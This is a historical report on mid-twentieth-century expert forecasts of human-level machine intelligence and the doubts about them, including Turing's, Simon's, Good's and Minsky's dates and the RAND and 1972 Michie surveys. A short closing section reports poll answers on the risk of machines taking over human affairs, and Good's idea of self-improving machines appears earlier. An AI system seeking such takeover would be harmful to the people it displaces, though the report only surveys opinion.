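# Expert forecasts of human-level machine intelligence before 2000, and the reasons given for doubt

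## What was being forecast, and what could machines do at the time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that require thought when people do them. The first computers that could hold a program in memory ran at the end of the 1940s, and the field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Within a few years, some of its founders were predicting when a machine would match the human mind, and several of the best-known predictions gave dates before 2000. Others inside and outside the field thought such dates were much too early, and a few thought machines could never match the human mind.

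In this report, human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks an adult human can. Early forecasters rarely used the phrase, and they had very different achievements in mind. Some were far easier than others, so a forecast date means little unless we know what the forecaster was predicting.

### What the forecasters had in mind

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test based on conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) found the question of whether machines can think too vague to argue about and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them written questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.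 The questions can touch almost any subject (Turing's samples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem), but looks and physical strength don't count. Turing forecast that machines would reach a more modest standard in about fifty years, when an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts that, in a 1952 radio discussion, he said a test with "no questions barred" would take at least a hundred.

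Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, forecast much more than five minutes of typed conversation. In a 1957 lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they predicted machines that could handle a range of problems "coextensive" with the range to which people had applied their minds. That is close to human-level machine intelligence as defined above, though they did not specify how well the machines would have to perform.

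Simon later wrote of machines capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level machine intelligence, because of the context. Simon was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever has the greatest relative edge in it, and he expected people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. The passage can also be read as a forecast of human-level machine intelligence, since Simon's claim was about what machines could technically do and his reasons for expecting people to keep some jobs were economic.

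Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, used the phrase "adult human level" to report a poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists but did not define it, so presumably each of them supplied a meaning. Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, was much more careful in defining a lower target, a laboratory "working model" of a thinking system. Among other things, it would have to form an internal picture of its surroundings, use that picture to make plans, recover when a plan failed and learn from its record of successes and failures. He credited the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon with only one of the seven abilities on his list. He thought walking to the tobacconist and back was a harder mission, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked, and nobody can write a routine in advance for everything that might happen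 on the way. Michie believed that primitive working models were not very far off, but he treated near-human performance as a separate, further step, and a hasty reader could easily confuse the two forecasts.

The statistician I. J. Good set the most demanding standard. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. A predicted date for the first ultraintelligent machine is also a latest date for human-level machine intelligence.

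The cleanest measurement of how far a definition can move a forecast date comes from long after 2000. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked about human-level performance in two ways. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but the 50 per cent date for every *occupation* was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the second event ought to arrive with the first or soon after it.

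Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Considering particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, may have made respondents to the second question more cautious. Some may have pictured more physical work, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. The gap also appears in other rounds of the survey. The 2016 round, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gave 45 years for all tasks and 122 for all jobs. In the latest round, conducted in December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The form of the question affects the answers even under a single definition. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for all-task machines was 17 years among researchers who named the year by which the odds would be even, and 34 years among those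 who gave probabilities for fixed years.

So two forecasters of the 1960s could differ by decades on paper and have the same expectations about machines.

### Two kinds of doubt

Doubters also disagreed with each other. Some held that a thinking machine was impossible in principle. Others thought one was possible but that researchers had badly underestimated how far off it was. Only the second group was disputing the forecasters' dates.

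Three writers made the best-known objections in principle. Mortimer Taube, an information scientist, argued in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) that a computer can only carry out formal procedures and that much of human thought, including translation, cannot be reduced to them. In the same year the philosopher John Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a machine is such a system, whereas a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols so well that his written replies pass for a native speaker's. He still understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. These objections don't help to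 predict when machines might match human performance. Searle accepts that a machine could do so and denies only that it would understand. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that Lucas's argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, and that it implicitly treats a real program as a perfect reasoner that instantly proves everything provable. Taube's argument does bear on performance, and a good enough translating machine would count against it, but he held that machines would never succeed, so his argument gives no date either.

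### Search, rules and weights

Most early AI programs worked by search. A program starts from a situation, such as a board position or an unproved theorem, lists the possible steps and the steps that could follow each of them, and looks for a path to the goal. With ten choices at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. An IBM 704, a large scientific computer of the mid-1950s, would have needed about three days to check them at one instruction per sequence, and a real program would need far more instructions than that. Sequences of twelve steps would have taken over nine months. This rapid growth in the number of sequences is known as the combinatorial explosion, and Michie called it the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher.

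The standard defence is heuristic search, in which the programmer supplies rules of thumb for deciding which steps to try first and which to ignore. In chess or checkers, the program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, such as a count of the pieces, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as strongly as possible. Michie remarked that such a formula is a covert way of giving the program human knowledge of the problem, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

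Knowledge can make a search unnecessary as well as shorten it. Michie's example, which he took from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, is a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trial and error is hopeless, and gets worse as the board grows. But each domino covers one black square and one white, and the missing corners are the same colour, so dominoes can't cover the board, whether it has eight squares a side or eighty. At the time, no program could discover useful facts of that kind for itself.

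Programs like these use symbolic methods, in which people write down explicit symbols and rules and the machine manipulates them. To recognise the letter A, for example, a programmer might write that it has two sloping strokes and a crossbar. A program that uses statistical methods instead starts with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, usually called weights, and changes them as it runs through labelled examples until its answers are mostly right. Nobody writes the rule, and it may be hard to say afterwards what it is. Neural networks, loosely inspired by nerve cells, are the best-known statistical method.

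### What the programs did

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist running in 1956. It proved theorems in elementary logic by working backwards from the statement to be proved towards axioms and theorems it had already stored. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. The program could handle only formulas in the book's notation.

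The same three men followed it with the General Problem Solver, which separated the solving method from the description of the problem. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new, smaller goal. This worked on logic exercises and on puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. For every new puzzle, however, a person had to supply the objects, the permitted actions and a table showing which actions reduced which differences, and this was arguably much of the thinking. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, judged that several programs of the day could rival people "in restricted areas" and hoped that the General Problem Solver might remove some of the restrictions. One of the programs he had in mind proved geometry theorems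 on an IBM 704 at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that combined the usual lookahead search with statistics. It adjusted the weights in its scoring formula as it played and stored positions for later use. Michie judged that it eventually played as well as a good county player, and much better than Samuel. Although it played only checkers, it showed that a program could surpass its author's skill.

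The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. He first simulated it on an IBM 704, and his group then built it in hardware with a grid of 400 light sensors. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and answered yes if the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, it adjusted the weights. This let it learn to distinguish simple shapes and letters from examples alone. It could not plan or use language, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that, with only one layer of adjustable weights, it could never learn some patterns.

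SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished at MIT around 1970, was the most impressive program to watch. A person typed ordinary English, and the program moved coloured blocks about on a simulated table, answered questions about them and explained its actions. It could interpret pronouns and ambiguous phrases because it held a complete model of the table, but it had no information about anything else. Winograd illustrated what was missing with a sentence in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if the ending is changed to say that "they" advocated revolution, it refers to the women. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to rely on common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts that people use without stating them, in this case about councils and protests.

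At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg developed DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a chart of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Michie gave the example of an ether whose atoms can form 11,428,365 different structures. The program's chemical rules and the spectrum cut these to 22,366, and one further measurement left a single candidate. Michie reported that DENDRAL did better than postdoctoral chemists on certain families of compounds. The program was useful only for this kind of chemistry.

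### How fast the computers were

A machine's throughput is the number of elementary operations it performs per second, often given in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The figures below are rounded, and those for memory show the most each machine could hold.

| Machine | Year | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer | about 1950 | under 1,000 | 20 kilobytes |
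| IBM 704 | 1954 | 40,000 | 150 kilobytes |
| DEC PDP-10 | late 1960s | 400,000 | 1 megabyte |
| IBM System/370 Model 168 | early 1970s | 2.5 million | 8 megabytes |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 1985 | 2 billion | 2 gigabytes |
| ASCI Red supercomputer | 1997 | 1 trillion | 600 gigabytes |

The first four speeds count simple instructions, while the two supercomputer speeds count arithmetic on numbers with decimal points, which takes more work. Comparisons across the table are therefore accurate only to within a factor of about ten. The Manchester machine is the one Turing worked with in 1950. He estimated that its whole store held about as much as 33 sheets of paper covered in digits, most of it on slow magnetic tracks. The PDP-10 was the main computer in American AI laboratories, where many users commonly shared one machine. Few AI researchers ever had a supercomputer to themselves.

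Price matters as much as top speed, because it limits what an ordinary laboratory can use. In *ROBOT* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted 150 computers by the computing power that $1,000 would buy. His figure shows that power growing about a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and faster after that.

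## What dates did the first researchers give?

Few researchers in the 1950s and 1960s published a date for human-level machine intelligence or anything close to it. The table lists the main forecasts, with phrases such as "within twenty years" converted to calendar years. The wording of every forecast except Turing's comes from Muehlhauser's quotations of the originals.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
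|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | A machine that interrogators identify no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes | about 2000 |
| 1952 | Turing | A machine that stands a chance with "no questions barred" | 2052 or later |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer as world chess champion, and music that critics take seriously | 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 |
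| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1960 | Air Force study group, cited by Licklider | Machines that do much militarily significant thinking alone | not before 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines that "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | probably by 2000 |
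| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | "within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

Most of these forecasters explained why they thought such machines were possible, but said much less about why the machines would arrive in twenty years rather than in ten or a hundred.

### Turing's fifty years

Turing expected the machine in his five-minute forecast to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer. In the same paragraph, he also wrote that he believed educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

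Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but he did estimate how much storage a machine would need. Published figures for the brain ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this capacity, with most of the rest probably holding visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the imitation game, at least against a blind man. This was half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ digits. He thought computers were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

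The remaining task was the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His arithmetic is correct, since at about 330 days a year they would produce 10⁹ digits. But he took the fifty years as given and calculated how many programmers he would need. With twice as many, the work would have taken only twenty-five years. He hoped for a quicker method, which was to write a simpler program and teach it like a child, but he gave no estimate of how long that would take.

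Later writers have often changed this forecast in retelling it. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as "a 30% pass rate". The 30 per cent follows from Turing's figures, but he never called it a pass. In his game, the machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when the players are a man and a woman. *What Next?* (1999), a list of research goals for computing, treats 30 per cent as the pass mark and says Turing argued that computers would be intelligent in fifty years, although it also quotes the passage in which he dismisses the question of whether machines can think as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". One web transcription of Turing's paper drops the superscript from the storage capacity and gives it as "109" instead of 10⁹, whereas *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) prints it correctly.

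Turing's longer estimate comes from a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. By then the test had changed. According to the summary published with Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a jury replaced the single interrogator and judged many times, sometimes with a real man in place of the machine. To pass, the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. When Newman spoke of "no questions barred", Turing answered "at least 100 years".

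IEEE Spectrum concludes that Turing never predicted a machine would pass his test around 2000. That seems right for the full test. The two estimates are compatible if the five-minute game was an early milestone and the jury a much harder test, but Turing may also have become more cautious. The philosopher Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper reproduces an exchange from the same discussion. Newman remarked that a program to analyse chess completely would take an hour or two to write and thousands of millions of years to run, and Turing replied that "this time factor" would involve all the real technical difficulty. Two years earlier, Turing had thought that speed was hardly a problem. But Newman was talking about exhaustive search, so the remark might not apply to a machine that learns.

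### Simon's ten years and twenty years

Simon made the ten-year predictions in a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published in 1958. The deadline covered only specific achievements, including a computer becoming world chess champion and a computer writing music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". Simon also made a much larger claim, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people do, but he said only that this would happen "in a visible future".

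Muehlhauser finds the larger claim unclear but thinks, reasonably, that alongside the ten-year predictions it suggests Simon expected very general systems within a few decades. Someone who expects a machine chess champion in ten years may expect everything else to take far longer, so 1967 is not Simon's date for human-level machine intelligence. Simon based his predictions on the programs that he and his colleagues already had. He said that machines that think, learn and create were "now in the world" and that their abilities would increase rapidly.

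Simon's 1960 forecast is harder to interpret. He predicted that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work within twenty years, but he expected comparative advantage to leave people some of it, including "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving", meaning problems with no set procedure. He expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

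This picture of 1980 makes more sense if Simon meant that engineers would be able to build a machine for any particular job, often at a price not worth paying, than if he expected cheap machines that could match people at everything. A different machine for each job would satisfy that forecast, and none would need an adult human's range of abilities. Comparative advantage doesn't settle which he meant, because people would keep some jobs under it even if machines were better at all of them. The twenty years may not be a careful estimate, since Simon was describing the occupations of "twenty years hence" and may have used the same horizon for the technology. Some lists wrongly give the deadline as 1985 because they date the sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book.

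### Good's moving dates

Good gave four dates in eleven years. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if anyone managed it in the next hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", or more likely than not. Once people had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to design a better one, and Good expected an "explosion" of progress to follow.

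In 1962 Good noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lay in reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is "totally unable to play draughts". Going from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more money, but he thought it would probably be possible. A baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, which is about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

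Good's argument concerns the order of the steps and gives no basis for the date 1978. It also assumes that evolutionary time is a good guide to engineering difficulty, which is far from obvious. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the usual optimism of the period, because Samuel already had a program that played draughts (checkers) but nobody had a machine comparable to a lizard. If Good was right about which steps were hard, the game-playing programs had made almost no progress on them.

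In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1970 he gave the date as "c. 1994 ± 10".

The changing target could explain some of this movement, since a useful artificial brain need not surpass every human intellect, but it can't explain the gap between 1962 and 1970. The machine he imagined in 1962, which could take over the most difficult problems of science, is very close to an ultraintelligent machine. Over those eight years his central date became sixteen years later, so the wait he expected grew by eight years.

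### Licklider, Minsky and McCarthy

Licklider gave no date of his own for thinking machines, but he cited a study group on the Air Force's future research problems. The group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance", which is a much lower standard than human-level intelligence. Licklider wanted people and computers to work in close partnership in the meantime, though his case for this did not depend on the 1980 date. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

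Minsky's two forecasts were less precise about time. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33, so he was allowing perhaps fifty years. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which gives a date in the 1990s. As evidence, he listed things machines had begun to do: play games, learn to play them, handle abstract non-numerical mathematics, and deal with expressions in ordinary language. He was extrapolating from the existence of these programs and had no measure of how far each still had to go.

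According to a book that Moravec published in 1988, John McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years, by 1973. This is the most ambitious deadline for a laboratory, and Moravec called the aim "then-plausible". But the wording is Moravec's, from twenty-five years later, and a project's goal is not quite a forecast, since people often set themselves targets that they expect to miss. Muehlhauser nevertheless guesses that McCarthy was about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky in the early years. McCarthy's own recollection supports this guess. At a conference in 2006, he said that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

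### The quotation in *Life*

The shortest forecast attributed to any of the founders is probably not genuine. On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a mobile robot built at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach wrote that many of the other researchers he checked this with thought the timetable a little wishful, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years".

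Minsky denied the quotation. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a 1993 history of AI, reports that Minsky did so vehemently when he saw the article and issued a letter denouncing it. Pamela McCorduck, another AI historian, mentions a long rebuttal of the quotations. Muehlhauser did not find a copy and asks whether one survives. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said that at the time he had held the view he credited to McCarthy, that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years".

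That last recollection is weak evidence. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing the remark dates from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy saying anything similar is from 1977. Minsky had an obvious reason to disown the forecast once it had failed by 1978, but by Crevier's account he first denied it in 1970, when the deadline was still years away.

Other evidence against Darrach does not depend on Minsky. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many direct quotations in the article were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but according to Raphael, the laboratory was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Raphael might have been embarrassed by the article, but some of its errors can be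 checked without relying on him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when by Crevier's account it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

Minsky may still have said something of the kind, since a reporter who gets names wrong can get a quotation right. But three to eight years is much shorter than the "generation" Minsky had given in print three years earlier, and his published words are a much safer guide. The "15 years" attributed to his colleagues is no better supported, since it comes from the same reporter. Armstrong and colleagues cite the article as an example of the claim that AI was "just around the corner", which fairly describes what *Life* told its readers.

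### Why the optimism looked reasonable

Even if we set aside the *Life* quotation, several able people expected enormous progress within a few decades. Much of what they could see at the time supported that expectation.

Early computers carried out difficult mathematics, and the Logic Theorist was proving theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in the same year as the Dartmouth workshop. High-level reasoning needs relatively little computation, while perception and movement need a huge amount, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) point out in *AI prediction case study 1* that nobody had yet recognised this in 1955. Most people find proving theorems harder than understanding a sentence or crossing a room, so it was natural to suppose that computers would soon manage those too. There was no particular reason to think that analysing English would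 be much harder than what computers could already do.

Armstrong and his co-authors examine the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester wrote in 1955. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer. The four asked for ten men and two months, and hoped for "a significant advance" on at least one of a list of problems that included using language, forming abstractions and self-improvement. Armstrong and his co-authors don't find the proposal especially overconfident. The organisers knew that exhaustive search was inefficient and that machines would have to cope with randomness and errors. They had also spent years reducing complicated problems to simple models and then improving them, and intelligence seemed to be another such problem. Logic and information theory had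 both advanced dramatically in recent decades.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that one could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else. On this view, a machine that could win the chess championship would be most of the way to a thinking machine, which makes Simon's prediction of a chess champion within ten years much bolder than it looks. Feigenbaum and McCorduck objected that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play chess badly. Turing had been more careful. He noted that many people favoured starting with chess, but said one could also give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English. He did not know which approach was right and recommended trying both.

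Some researchers also expected psychology to help. The writer Harvey Newquist reports that not knowing how people think seemed at first to be a minor problem, and that most of them expected to solve it within a matter of years. A program could then copy the way people think.

Computers became several hundred times faster between 1950 and the late 1960s. Turing thought that people doubted machines largely because every machine they had seen was ugly, inflexible and built for one narrow purpose. He attributed many of these limits to very small storage, which was clearly going to grow. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that even an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas". Shannon thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", but he warned in 1963 that predictions about technology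 tend to be too conservative, because people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially.

An outsider in 1960 also had less reason than we do to distrust experts who gave dates. Muehlhauser notes that long-range forecasting was prestigious in those decades and received plenty of government money. The best-known evidence that experts forecast poorly, from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, did not appear until 2005.

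There were still reasons for caution. *AI prediction case study 1* says that in 1955, early success could as plausibly have meant that researchers had started with the easy problems as that the same methods would solve the rest. The programs alone could not show which was true. The hardware was another reason for doubt. The IBM 701 could hold 73,728 binary digits, and the lowest estimate Turing cited for the brain was more than 100,000 times larger. Anyone who hoped to make such a machine think had to assume that most of the brain's capacity was irrelevant to thinking. Turing had said he believed this. The Dartmouth organisers seem to have taken it for granted, and nobody in 1955 knew enough about the brain to say whether they were wrong.

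## How many of their colleagues agreed?

Nobody seems to have polled computer scientists in the 1950s about when machines would match people, so for the years of Simon's first forecasts we have only recollections and arguments. Good (1962) recalled that most scientists had at first denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. People at computing conferences liked to say that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do, except when it breaks down. Good thought this remark was becoming less convincing now that programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. He was an enthusiast describing people he disagreed with, and he gave no numbers, but his account doesn't suggest that most of the profession agreed with Simon.

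Several of the main figures met on a panel at MIT in 1961, and Martin Greenberger published the proceedings the following year. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, doubted the enthusiasts' hopes, and McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static. Two people could agree about every program then running and still disagree in this way, because a sceptic could point to how little the programs did, while an optimist could point to how recently no such programs had existed. Minsky made his remark about the IBM 704 with a larger memory in the same discussion. If he was right that such a machine might be enough, the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to program it.

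Shannon described opinion about computers as a spectrum, an idea he took from the mathematician Edward Moore. That is probably a better description than two opposing camps, but it doesn't show where most people stood. Three surveys from the next twelve years give a rough idea.

### RAND's automation panel

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, asked experts what the next fifty years would bring. They used the Delphi method, which replaces face-to-face debate with questionnaires. Each expert answers alone, sees a summary of the group's answers and of the reasons for unusual ones, and may then revise. This is meant to stop people from following the majority or defending a view merely because they have already stated it publicly.

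Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects ranging from population to space travel, each received four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14 or 15 people on a panel replied in each round, so the dates for automation come from a very small group.

The automation panel's closest item to human-level machine intelligence was a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150", where comprehending meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. For each event, Gordon and Helmer report the year by which respondents thought it as likely as not to have happened. The panel's median for the IQ machine appears to be after 1984 and no later than 2000, because Gordon and Helmer leave such machines out of their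 composite picture of 1984 but include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in their picture of 2000.

Fewer than one person in a thousand scores over 150 on an IQ test, but this target is well below human level in most other ways, because a machine could reach it without being able to hold a conversation, learn a job or cross a room. The panel expected it before self-driving cars on automated highways, and even before newspapers printed in people's homes. A respondent who thought of the IQ test as a set of puzzles could reasonably give an early date for it and a very late one for a machine with an adult's full range of abilities.

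Answers on speculative items varied enormously. The automation and science panels both considered a direct link between brain and computer that would extend a person's intelligence. The automation panel's median was 2010, but the middle half of its answers ran from 1985 to 2600. The science panel's median was 2020, and at least a quarter of its members answered "never" or close to it.

Repeated rounds brought answers closer together, but this is poor evidence that they became more accurate. The science panel's median estimate of when personality-changing drugs would be widely used and socially accepted was 2050 at first, 2000 in the next round, and 1983 in the last. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed. They could not say how much of the shift came from experts changing their minds, and they did not claim that any of the forecasts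 were reliable.

### The poll of 1972

Michie reported a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. It was the first known survey with a direct question about human-level machines. Respondents were asked how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". They were also asked when the field would produce significant industrial spin-off, when it would contribute to the study of the brain, and when brain studies would contribute to it.

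Michie printed the answers as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, put them in a table, which gives this split for the human-level question:

| Expected wait | Equivalent date | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | by 1992 | 27% |
| Between 20 and 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | after 2022 | 42% |

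The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The largest group expected to wait more than fifty years, and nearly three quarters expected to wait more than twenty. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, overstates the second point by saying that *almost all* respondents expected to wait over twenty years. The same page also describes respondents as roughly divided between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty, which fits the table much better.

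Sources also differ on how many people answered. Michie gives sixty-seven for the whole poll, while Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts sixty-three respondents. Most likely, four people skipped the human-level question. Michie refers to "those replying" when he reports another question, so evidently not everyone answered every question. But nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the percentages can't confirm either count, since neither sixty-three nor sixty-seven answers would give all three figures with ordinary rounding. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

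Not knowing how the sixty-seven were chosen matters far more. Michie does not describe the sampling, and AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. We also don't know how many people declined to answer, or how many of the sixty-seven built AI programs and how many only worked in related fields. A random sample of this size would give the 27 per cent a margin of error of about eleven points either way, but that calculation doesn't apply without random sampling, and the true uncertainty could be larger. People who thought the subject was hopeless might have gone into other fields and never received the questionnaire, and people with no patience for speculation might have thrown it away.

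The answer options were also coarse. Grace infers from the graph that there were only five, and suggests that people who expected a wait of thirty-five years may have rounded it up to fifty. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, but if most people who chose it had thirty or thirty-five years in mind, the median expectation would have been a date in the 2000s. Someone who expected human-level machines in 2030 and someone who thought they would never come would both have ticked the last box, so we can't tell from the poll how many respondents doubted the date and how many doubted that such a machine was possible.

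As Michie words the question, respondents also weren't asked how confident they were. "Estimated number of years" might mean the time until the odds are even, as it did for the RAND panels, or the time until the respondent is nearly sure. The two can easily be decades apart. A cautious person who thought there was an even chance by 1990 might have ticked fifty years to be safe, and would then look like a sceptic. Someone else might have given the earliest date that seemed realistic. We can't correct for this because we don't know how most people read the question.

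Even with these faults, the poll is good evidence that not everyone in the field expected human-level machines by about 1980 or 1990. Of those polled, 42 per cent said more than fifty years. If the whole field had shared Simon's view, it would take a very odd sample or reading of the question to produce that result.

### The question about takeover

The poll also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". On a separate question, most respondents thought achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither.

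Michie gives no probabilities for these words, so one person may have called a risk substantial that another would have called negligible. The question also concerned *ultimate* takeover, with no deadline, so someone could expect no human-level machine before 2022 and still think the risk overwhelming. Michie does not report how the answers to the two questions were related, so we can't tell whether the people who expected such machines soonest were also the most worried.

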